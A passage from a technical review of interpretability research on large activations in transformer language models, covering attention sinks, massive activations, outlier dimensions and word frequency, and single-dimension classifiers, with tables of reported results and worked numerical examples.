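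**Attention uses the token as a sink.** A nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key and value. In some heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than they match ordinary keys. From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, Sun and colleagues found that attention scores for ordinary tokens were mostly negative and those for the spiking tokens slightly positive, enough to attract most of the weight. They then split the attention output at token *k* into two sums,

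output(*k*) = Σ(*i* in *C*) *pᵢvᵢ* + Σ(*i* not in *C*) *pᵢvᵢ*,

where *C* is the set of spiking tokens, *pᵢ* is the attention weight that *k* gives to token *i*, and *vᵢ* is that token's value vector. The sum over *C* was almost identical at every token and for different prompts. Attention therefore adds roughly the same vector everywhere, as a bias would.

If massive activations serve to supply this bias, a model that is given the bias directly should not develop them. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, unconnected to any token. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra key. The form of the bias matters, because massive activations still appeared when the extra key and value were fixed at zero, and when the model had an extra value vector that it added without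 any attention weight.

### Whether sinks depend on spikes

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace spikes to an early feed-forward layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, the same layer that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports for the larger Qwen3-8B. After this layer, the first token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs from different tasks. Shi and colleagues describe a single layer, while the other paper lists two for Qwen2.5-7B. They also attribute part of the effect to RMSNorm, because the first token's vector at layer 7 is concentrated in dimensions with large learned gains. This may only be a difference in where the gains are counted, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold them into the weights of the layer that follows.

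The papers disagree more seriously about whether spikes cause sinks. Shi and colleagues treat sinks as a consequence of spikes, because spikes make the first token's vector nearly the same for every input, so its key becomes a fixed target for attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues consider the link incidental. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time, and measured the largest spike and the "sink ratio", an index of how common sinks are.

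| Training set-up | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normaliser replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models have sinks but much smaller spikes, and the last has far fewer sinks but a spike ten times larger. Sinks therefore don't need massive activations. Shi and colleagues could still be right about an ordinary trained model, where sinks may form from spikes because spikes are available. But they also observed a sink in the attention part of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward part writes the spike. They explain this by saying the first token's direction was already rigid by then. If so, a sink can form before the value becomes enormous.

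*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that spikes and sinks play different roles in limiting how much attention mixes information between tokens. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, because attention weight on the sink does not go to other tokens. Spikes limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens. A plausible reason is that the sink attracts so much attention that its content would otherwise spread through the whole text, and the spike removes nearly all of that content at normalisation. One experiment fits this reading well. In a model with no massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back, as one would expect if a sink with no content to pass on does not need a spike.

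*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also links spikes to limited mixing. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks appeared when the first token's vector became extremely large in the middle layers. At the same point, a text's vectors became compressed, varying along fewer directions. The paper proposes that models mix information broadly in early layers, compute with little mixing in the middle, and refine their predictions at the end.

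These accounts all describe the spike as nearly constant, but they don't establish whether the sink's *effect* is constant too. A head with one sink outputs roughly *p·v*(sink) + (1 − *p*)·(average over the other tokens). The vector *v*(sink) is fixed, but *p*, the share of attention that goes to the sink, can depend on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think it does, so that the sink controls the strength of the head's output. In their experiments, sinks almost disappeared (a ratio of 6.4%) when each head had a separate gate computed from the current vector, but the ratio was still 41.3% when each head's gate had a fixed setting. Their view is hard to reconcile with the near-identical sums that the 2024 study found in LLaMA2-7B, which suggest that *p* varies little there. If *p* does vary, the information about the input is in the match between the other tokens' queries and the sink's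 key, and the spike only supplies the fixed key.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the sink token holds content. Some researchers see it as a null position for when no token deserves attention, while others think the model stores information there to retrieve later. Some image models offer a test of the second view because they have extra "register" tokens, which their designers thought would gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced the entire vector of every register with its average at every layer, and in the largest model accuracy stayed at 87.0%, so those registers were not storing anything about the image that the classification needed. Language models could be different, but in a spiking token everything except the spike reaches the next layer at a tiny fraction of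 its usual size, which leaves little room to store information.

### Large values inside attention

The strongest evidence that very large values matter for content comes from the queries and keys that attention computes from the residual stream, not from the residual stream itself. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the overall size of each query and key coordinate across all tokens of a text. They called a coordinate massive if its size was more than five times the average for its head. Despite the similar name, these massive values behave differently from massive activations.

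| | Massive activations | Massive values in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Residual stream | Queries and keys, but not values |
| Tokens | A few, typically the first | Measured over the whole text |
| First appearance | After a few layers in most models | Layer 1 |
| GPT-2 | Present | Absent |

Jin and colleagues trace the large values to rotary position encoding, a method that marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key. Pair *j* turns by 10000^(−2*j*/*d*) radians per token, where *d* is the number of coordinates in the head. With *d* = 128, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, while the slowest turns by about 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. The large values cluster in the slow pairs, where position has little effect on the match between query and key. Jin and colleagues conclude that these coordinates carry mostly meaning.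 They found the clusters in the rotary-encoding models they examined, but not in GPT-2, OPT or Jamba, which don't use rotary encoding.

To test what the values do, they replaced the largest one in each head with the average over the whole query or key tensor (the array of all its entries), but only while the model read the prompt. The results for Llama3-8B were:

| Task | Normal | Largest values replaced | Other values replaced |
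|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a six-character passkey in filler text | 100% | 9.0% | 100% |
| IMDB (is the film review positive?) | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Cities (is this city in that country?) | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about celebrities | 95.0% | 73.0% | 95.5% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |

Performance collapsed on tasks that depend on the prompt, while recall of facts stored in the weights fell much less. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A model that had lost only the sentiment of a film review would still be right about half the time by guessing, so the 11% score on IMDB means the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. Its text on that task had also become highly repetitive. GSM8K needs a long chain of correct steps, so a damaged model has many chances to fail. Cities is a yes-or-no task,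 so its score has a floor of about 50%. In Gemma2-9B, the same intervention lowered that score from 99.7% to 76.4%, about halfway to the floor.

A second experiment addresses part of this objection. Jin and colleagues told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States, counting the real-world answer as correct. Intact models scored about 50%, apparently because the false statement misled them. Models with the large values replaced scored well above that. General damage wouldn't make a model more accurate, so replacing the large values seems to weaken the model's use of the prompt in particular.

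But breaking attention should cause a selective loss of context, whatever the broken part contains. Information moves between tokens only through attention, while much of a model's factual recall can rely on its feed-forward weights. If the large values were constants that attention needs to work properly, removing them would also do the most harm to tasks that depend on the prompt.

The replacement values can't settle this. Jin and colleagues also tried zero and the minimum, and GSM8K accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 4.0% each time. Their "average" is taken over the whole tensor, so using it removes the large value just as zero does. Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own average, which kept it large. The comparable test here would fix each large coordinate at its own average, and there is a real chance that this would hurt performance. Suppose a query coordinate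 is always 20, and the matching key coordinate is −10 at one token and −9 at another. After division by √128, the scores differ by about 1.8, so the second token gets nearly six times as much attention. A constant query can amplify a small difference between keys, and that difference could depend on meaning. The experiments show that the model depends on these values when it uses context, but not that any of them encodes a concept.

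Deleting spikes in the residual stream can cause a similar pattern of damage. Su and colleagues tested six small hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with layers that need less compute and have a fixed-size memory. Spikes in these models peak just before each remaining full attention layer. Zeroing the four largest coordinates of the first token at each of those points cut average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4%. The loss was small on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge (70.1% to 66.8%), and severe on the hardest test of finding an item in a long text (36.9% to 4.3%). Zeroing four random coordinates had almost no effect in the two models where they tried it. In the same two models, replacing each spike with its dimension's average also lowered retrieval accuracy. That average was small enough to remove the spike, so the result doesn't contradict the harmless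 averaging in LLaMA2-7B. Much of the loss from deleting the spikes remained when Su and colleagues held the normaliser's divisor at its usual value, so the harm can't come only from other entries growing when the outlier disappears. Losing the sink's fixed key and value is a likely cause of the rest, and would hurt retrieval most even if the first token carried no information about the text.

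## Do outlier dimensions track how common a word is rather than what it means?

Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, and their values vary enough to carry some information about the text. Two groups have linked them to word frequency, but they used the frequencies of different tokens. Puccetti and colleagues compared outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa with how common the *input* token is, the token the vector belongs to. Macocco and colleagues studied models that write text one token at a time, and compared outliers with how common the predicted *next* token is.

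### Common words going in

Puccetti and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT and recorded the values in dimensions 308 and 381 at every layer. They correlated the size of these values with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation peaked at about 0.5 before fine-tuning on MNLI and about 0.3 after. It was much lower for random dimensions. Leaving out BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text and are extremely frequent, did not change the overall trend.

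A correlation of 0.5 with word frequency accounts for only a quarter of the variance in these dimensions (0.5² = 0.25), so most of it comes from something else. Raw frequency is also heavily skewed. "The" can be thousands of times as common as an ordinary noun, so a few very common tokens could produce most of the correlation.

If frequency explains why the model needs these dimensions, removing them should do the most harm in the layers where their correlation with word frequency is strongest. For dimension 381, the correlation and the harm both peak in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but removal does the most harm in the late layers. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 behaves like 381, and dimension 77 behaves like 308. The outliers that fit the frequency explanation also matter more to performance. Removing 588 alone cut RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy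 from 87.6% to 59.4%, while removing 77 alone cut it only to 85.5%.

Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency causes outliers by training three smaller BERT models on altered versions of the same text. In one version, they replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones, which flattened the frequency distribution.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Without the most harmful outlier |
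|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator token only once per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

When frequencies were flattened, the model hardly depended on its outliers. But random replacement also garbles the language, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the outliers may matter less simply because the model is worse. The middle row is hard to explain by frequency alone, because separators were about ten times rarer there, yet removing the worst outlier did more than twice as much damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

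Their results from other kinds of data are also mixed. They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two outliers in an image model, and removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

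### Position as a rival explanation

An earlier paper, *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020), traced the same dimensions to positional embeddings. These are learned vectors, one for each position in the text, that BERT and RoBERTa add to the token's own embedding. In the paper's BERT model, dimension 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of token vectors, and it was already extreme in the positional embedding for position one. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 was the largest entry in 99.8% of positional embeddings from the fourth position onwards.

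Luo and colleagues then trained a probe to predict a token's position from its vector. They scored each dimension's contribution as |*wᵢvᵢ*|, where *vᵢ* is the dimension's value and *wᵢ* is the probe's weight for it. The outliers scored highest, but this score favours large values, so even a dimension with the same value at every token can score highly.

Their stronger evidence comes from training RoBERTa with and without positional embeddings. The version without them had no outliers, but its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version, because it had no information about word order. As with the flattened word frequencies, the outliers disappeared from a model that had also lost much of its ability. Positional embeddings also can't be necessary for outliers in general, because LLaMA2-7B has outlier dimensions and uses rotary encoding, which adds no positional vector to the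 residual stream.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues also helps test whether these dimensions store meaning. They took vectors that RoBERTa had already computed, set dimensions 77 and 588 to zero, and trained a linear classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier was 88.7% accurate, compared with 88.4% with the outliers left in. Puccetti and colleagues disabled the same two dimensions inside a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on the same task, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 68.8%. The comparison isn't perfect, since Luo and colleagues' classifier could adapt to the missing values. Still, a linear classifier can evidently detect sentiment without these dimensions, even though the network relies on them to work properly.

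### Common words coming out

Macocco and colleagues had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 passages of 100 words. They then zeroed either the last-layer outliers (the dimensions whose median value is in the layer's top 1%) or all the other dimensions.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
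|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
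| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The final vector goes straight to the unembedding matrix, so zeroing an outlier here can't affect later layers or enlarge the other entries through normalisation.

The first five models in the table behave alike. Without their outliers, they lose 5 to 18 points of accuracy but still work, and they predict a wider range of tokens. With only the outliers, they mostly predict very common tokens. Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, and Llama predicted "in" for 15,172 and a comma for 10,063.

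Zeroing the outliers also weakens the link between how common a word is and how often the model predicts it. If one word is ten times as common as another, the intact Pythia model predicts it about 22 times as often (a slope of 1.35 on logarithmic scales), compared with about 5.5 times as often without the outliers (a slope of 0.74). So the intact model over-predicts common words, although this is partly because Macocco and colleagues counted only each model's top choice.

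In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a related bias in the full probability distribution of a smaller Pythia model. One neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer suppresses common words, which brings predictions closer to real word frequencies. This implies that the model would otherwise favour common words too much. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether such neurons and the outlier dimensions are part of the same mechanism.

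### How a large value favours "the"

Macocco and colleagues split a token's score, the dot product of the final vector *c* with the token's row *u* of the unembedding matrix, in two:

score = Σ(outliers) *cᵢuᵢ* + Σ(other dimensions) *cᵢuᵢ*.

In a made-up example, one outlier dimension always has the value 20. In the matching column of the unembedding matrix, the entry is 0.25 for "the", 0.10 for "its" and 0.05 for "States". The amounts that the other dimensions add to each token's logit depend on the text.

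| Next token | From the outlier | Others, after "the United" | Total | Others, after "at the end of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | **9** |
| its | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| States | 1 | 10 | **11** | −3 | −2 |

After "the United", the outlier favours "the" over "States" by 4 points, but the other dimensions favour "States" by 8. Their contribution of 10 can be the sum of 5,000 small ones, each a value of 0.2 multiplied by an entry of 0.01. The model predicts "States" with or without the outlier. After "at the end of", removing the outlier changes the prediction from "the" to "its", because "its" then scores 4.5 and "the" scores 4. Removing the outlier can therefore make a model less accurate while widening the range of words it predicts.

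Pythia's outliers raise the score of "the" even when it doesn't fit, as after "the United", rather than changing sign to penalise it. Macocco and colleagues checked the passages where Pythia predicted "States", and found that the outliers still added about 5 points to "the", roughly as much as when Pythia predicted "the". The other dimensions outweighed them. In Pythia, the 36 outliers contribute about as much to the score of a favoured token as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen follow the same pattern, except that OLMo's outliers lower every score but lower those of common tokens least, which has the same effect on the ranking.

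An advantage of 4 points multiplies the odds of "the" against "States" by *e*⁴, or about 55, in every context. Scores turn into probabilities through

*P*(word | text) ∝ exp(*b*) · exp(*s*),

where *b* is the outliers' contribution to the word's score and *s* is everyone else's. If *b* equalled the logarithm of the word's frequency, exp(*b*) would be the frequency itself. The other dimensions would then only have to represent how much more or less likely than usual the text makes that word.

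A model can also favour common words through an ordinary learned bias. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied the constant vector that GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds to every token's activations. In the smallest GPT-2, the amount this vector adds to each word's score has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. Removing the vector raised the divergence between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, removing it raised the divergence only to 0.17, so they must favour common words by other means.

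Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen use RMSNorm, which has no bias term, so they may need a large, steady activation to act as one. But that can't be the only reason for it. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) examined the average internal state of a small model, which on its own predicts tokens such as the comma, "and" and "the". Giving the model a separate learned output bias shrank that average state by only 6%. The paper suggests that the average state also helps keep the size of the vector steady for RMSNorm.

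Disabling outliers made BERT predict common tokens more often, whereas it made Pythia and similar models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the architecture or the definition of an outlier. The place of the ablation could matter too. Puccetti and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers in every layer, which damages the processing of context, but left in place the learned biases that favour common words in BERT's output stage. A model that can't use the context but keeps those biases would fall back on common words, which may explain the BERT result.

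### When the outliers appear and what makes them large

Versions of Pythia-12B saved during training show that it favoured common words before it had outlier dimensions that helped it do so. After 500 of 143,000 training steps, it had one outlier dimension, predicted only 667 distinct tokens, and overused "the", "that" and "and". In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that the predictions of every model they tested, including some that aren't transformers, first follow word frequency, then the frequency of word pairs, then that of longer sequences.

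| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact | Outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

The number of outliers rises sharply around step 3,000, when zeroing them still barely reduces accuracy. By the end of training, zeroing them reduces accuracy by 8.7 points, leaving the model no more accurate than it was at step 16,000. This suggests that the other dimensions come to rely on the outliers to supply the preference for common words.

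Fixed weights seem to produce the large values. Macocco and colleagues took the last matrix of Pythia's final feed-forward layer and found the directions into which it writes most strongly. In the second-strongest direction, 43 dimensions stand out, and 25 of them are outlier dimensions, although these make up only 0.7% of all dimensions. The final LayerNorm increases the values further, with outliers accounting for 16 of the 52 most extreme learned gains and 20 of the 39 most extreme biases. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite for outliers that are large throughout a model, where a tiny gain nearly removes the outlier after normalisation.

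### Is "this word is common" a concept?

A model could represent word frequency, and there is good evidence that five of the eight models use their last-layer outliers for it, because removing the outliers mainly changes the balance between common and rare words. In two of the others, OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the scores of favoured tokens cancel to about zero, and removing them lowers performance by less than half a point. In the third, StableLM, removing them lowers performance by 19 points, but the model then predicts far fewer distinct tokens, which is the opposite of what the frequency account implies.

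It is less clear whether word frequency can be read from the outliers. In the mechanism described above, the unembedding matrix stores the fact that "the" is common, in the column that the outlier multiplies, so the mechanism would work even if the activation were 20 for every text. Real outliers do vary, and in Pythia some of them correlate with the frequency of the predicted word much more strongly than most dimensions do. Outliers on their own also select different tokens for different passages, but usually the wrong ones. "The" and "a" together are the right answer for 7.5% of passages, so always answering "the" would be right at least 3.75% of the time if it is the more common of the two. Llama's outliers alone are right only 1.2% of the time. Fixing each outlier at its own average would show how much the variation matters, but Macocco and colleagues only tried setting them to zero.

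Many ordinary dimensions also correlate strongly with word frequency, so the correlation is not very specific to outliers. Common tokens are mostly punctuation and grammatical words, so outliers that seem to track frequency could instead be tracking grammatical role. On their own, Mistral's outliers often predict "two" and "large", which are not among the most common words in English. Comparing grammatical words with equally common nouns would help to separate the effects of frequency and grammatical role.

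In the "States" example, the ordinary dimensions provide the part of the score that depends on what the text is about, which is evidence against the largest values encoding meaning. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* that information about frequent words can also hide meaning. When they used language models' final vectors to judge how similar texts are, removing the directions most responsible for predicting common tokens improved scores by up to 14.1%. Those directions are mixtures of many dimensions, so the result doesn't show that deleting outlier dimensions would work as well.

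## Can a single outlier dimension carry the answer to a task?

The removal experiments discarded outlier dimensions, but Rudman and colleagues kept one and discarded all the other dimensions. They fine-tuned eight small models to answer two-choice questions about text, then tried to answer the same questions using only the value in the dimension with the highest variance. For GPT-2, accuracy at classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative was 91.77% with all 768 dimensions and 91.69% with that single value.

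### A classifier that reads one number

Four of the models (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) process a whole text at once, and the other four (GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia) predict text one token at a time. The largest has 410 million parameters. The five tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The models must decide whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing.

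A fine-tuned model ends with one vector per text, which a classifier turns into an answer. Rudman and colleagues took these vectors for 500 training texts, found the dimension *ρ* with the highest variance, and computed its average *μ*. They then replaced the classifier with the cut-off rule described earlier, which for a text with vector *x* is:

label = 1 if *x*(*ρ*) > *μ* + *ε*, and 0 otherwise.

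Suppose *ρ* averages 12 over the 500 texts and *ε* = −3.5 works best, so the cut-off is 8.5. A review with a value of −41 in that dimension falls below the cut-off and gets the label 0, negative. Rudman and colleagues tried values of *ε* in steps of 0.5 and both directions of the inequality, chose the combination that was most accurate on training data, and then scored the rule on separate validation data.

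The table shows accuracy with the full vector, then with the single dimension. The top row, taken from *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020), is the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | 51% | 51% | 53% | 68% | 63% |
| GPT-2 | 91.8 → 91.7 | 87.8 → 85.9 | 61.6 → 59.7 | 78.9 → 74.1 | 89.4 → 86.9 |
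| ALBERT | 91.9 → 84.3 | 91.3 → 88.2 | 66.7 → 63.1 | 87.0 → 79.7 | 90.0 → 85.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 89.3 → 86.6 | 85.4 → 82.9 | 61.8 → 50.0 | 74.7 → 68.3 | 89.1 → 85.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5 → 92.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 | 71.9 → 47.7 | 79.7 → 63.3 | 85.9 → 80.5 |
| BERT | 91.9 → 77.6 | 90.1 → 69.7 | 61.0 → 55.6 | 84.8 → 76.0 | 90.1 → 68.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.4 → 63.9 | 92.8 → 59.7 | 76.6 → 70.3 | 86.2 → 80.7 | 91.0 → 81.5 |
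| DistilBERT | 90.1 → 54.4 | 86.5 → 66.1 | 55.1 → 52.4 | 81.6 → 75.1 | 89.1 → 71.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 87.3 → 72.6 | 80.1 → 62.9 | 55.1 → 54.0 | 70.7 → 68.8 | 86.9 → 70.9 |

Rudman and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the full model's accuracy. GPT-2 loses about 3% on average, BERT 16%, and DistilBERT and RoBERTa 19%. Pythia-410M loses nothing on QNLI but a third of its accuracy on RTE.

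These percentages understate the losses, because guessing already scores about 57% on average across the five tasks. On MRPC, GPT-2 loses only 6% of its accuracy, but its advantage over guessing falls from about 10.5 points to 5.7. On the same five-task average, the single dimension keeps 91% of GPT-2's advantage over guessing and 81% of ALBERT's, but less than half for BERT, RoBERTa, Pythia-70M and DistilBERT (29%), which make up half the models tested.

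The perfect score transfer in Pythia-410M also seems to be based on very few texts. All ten of that model's scores are whole multiples of 1/128 (91.41% is 117/128), which would be very unlikely if they came from the full validation sets. Testing one batch of 32 texts in each of the four training runs would produce such scores. With so few answers, the standard error of a 91% score is at least 2.5 points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The drop on RTE is too large to attribute to the small sample.

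### The largest outlier is often the wrong one

BERT's highest-variance dimension gets only 69.7% on QNLI, but its fifth-highest comes within 0.56% of the full model. Rudman and colleagues therefore tested the rule on every dimension. The best one averaged 82.2% in BERT, compared with 83.6% for the full vector, and 87.7% in RoBERTa, compared with 88.2%. So even in models where the largest outlier performs poorly, there is usually a single dimension that nearly matches the full vector's accuracy.

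High variance narrows the search for the best dimension but doesn't identify it. That dimension's variance was at the 97th percentile on average in BERT and the 94th in RoBERTa, so roughly 20 and 45 dimensions, respectively, varied more. In Pythia-70M, it was only at the 58th percentile.

The best single dimension beat the full model in seven of the forty combinations of model and task. It would be surprising for a classifier to do worse with more information. The pattern suggests noise, since five of the seven cases are on RTE, where most of the models do little better than guessing, and the other two are from Pythia-410M. Taking the highest of several hundred scores also favours dimensions that did well by chance.

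### Did fine-tuning put the label there?

Rudman and colleagues did not apply their rule to the models before fine-tuning, so their experiment can't show whether the answer was already there. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) gives some evidence on this. Zhang, Liu and Shao trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same tasks with the main layers frozen, leaving only the word embeddings and the final classifier to change.

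| Model and task | Main layers frozen, full vector | Fully fine-tuned, highest-variance dimension only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 88.8% | 77.6% |
| BERT, MRPC | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 68.4% | 80.7% |
| RoBERTa, RTE | 53.9% | 70.3% |

The training details differ between the two papers, but the gaps are large. On MRPC, the frozen models barely beat guessing even with all their dimensions, while a single dimension does clearly better after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, then, that dimension did not hold a readable answer to whether two sentences mean the same thing. For sentiment, BERT's frozen layers already supported 88.8% accuracy, but there is no evidence that the information was in a single dimension.

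Rudman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adapts a small set of existing outlier dimensions to store information about the task. In GPT-2, for example, the three largest outliers stayed the same after fine-tuning, while the variance of the largest rose from 619 to 3,512. A dimension that tracked word frequency in the original model could therefore carry a sentiment label in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning may reuse existing outliers because some dimensions have large learned gains, so a small change upstream can change their values a lot.

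BERT fits this pattern less well. It had two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards, counted across all tasks and runs, so at least 60 were new. The highest variance rose from 0.10 to 4.87. Broader training seems to change outliers much less. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* found that instruction tuning left their sizes and locations largely unchanged in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, though it measured magnitude rather than variance.

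Zhang and colleagues also describe "outlier dimensions" that emerge during fine-tuning, and disabling them hurts performance. But they use the term for individual weights that change by an unusually large amount, so their finding doesn't replicate the one about activations.

### Separation can create the variance

Across most models and tasks, Rudman and colleagues found that the higher a dimension's variance, the better it did alone. It is natural to conclude that high-variance dimensions are good places to store an answer. But storing an answer in a dimension also raises its variance. If two equally common classes average +*m* and −*m* in a dimension, and each has a standard deviation of *σ*, then

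variance = *σ*² + *m*².

With bell-shaped classes and *σ* = 1, the best cut-off performs as follows:

| *m* | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | 10 | 99.9% |

If most dimensions in a model have *m* = 0, their average variance is close to 1, and a dimension with *m* = 2 has about five times that variance. It reaches the outlier threshold only because it separates the classes. Rudman and colleagues measured variance after fine-tuning, on texts from the task itself, so their definition partly selects dimensions that fine-tuning has made useful for the task.

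By the same formula, GPT-2's 91.7% accuracy on SST-2 implies that roughly two thirds of the dimension's variance comes from the difference between positive and negative reviews. The share is about a fifth for BERT's largest outlier on QNLI, which would explain why that dimension classifies so badly.

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue more generally that a linear classifier does best when all texts with the same label have the same vector. With two labels, the vectors would then occupy only two points, and all the variance would lie along the line between them. They tested this by adjusting sentence vectors directly to suit a linear classifier on eight GLUE tasks, including all five used by Rudman and colleagues. In every case, the classes became better separated and the variance became less even.

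Real fine-tuning moves in this direction too. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked the centres of three word classes, which began close together and moved apart during training. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes the extreme version, called neural collapse, in which a classifier's final vectors converge to their class averages late in training. With two classes, any coordinate in which the averages differ would then classify the training texts perfectly. The highest-variance coordinate would have the widest gap between averages, but it would be no better at the task than a coordinate with a gap a hundredth as wide.

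The choice of cut-offs may strengthen the correlation further. In a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the cut-off one step of 0.5 from the average puts practically every text on the same side. The average is then the only useful cut-off, and it may be a poor one when one answer is more common, as on MRPC and QQP.

But separation doesn't explain why the same coordinates stand out in different tasks and training runs, because it stretches the vectors along a direction that need not line up with any coordinate. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, some dimensions were outliers every time. The simple version of the argument also fits poorly with the two larger Pythia models, whose highest variance fell during fine-tuning, from 32.7 to 9.9 in Pythia-160M and from 12.2 to 6.5 in Pythia-410M. In those models, the spread within each class must have shrunk by more than the separation added. Comparing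 accuracy with the variance within each class, or with variance before fine-tuning, would show how much of the correlation remains when separation can't contribute to it.

### Rewarding uneven variance

If uneven variance only reflected the separation of classes, changing it directly could still affect performance, because forcing the variance to be even would push the classes back together. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed it by adding a term to the training loss:

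loss = classification loss + *λ*(1 − *I*).

Here *I* measures how evenly variance is spread across directions, from 0 (all along one) to 1 (equal along all). A positive *λ* penalises uneven variance and a negative *λ* rewards it. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, trying three positive and three negative values of *λ*.

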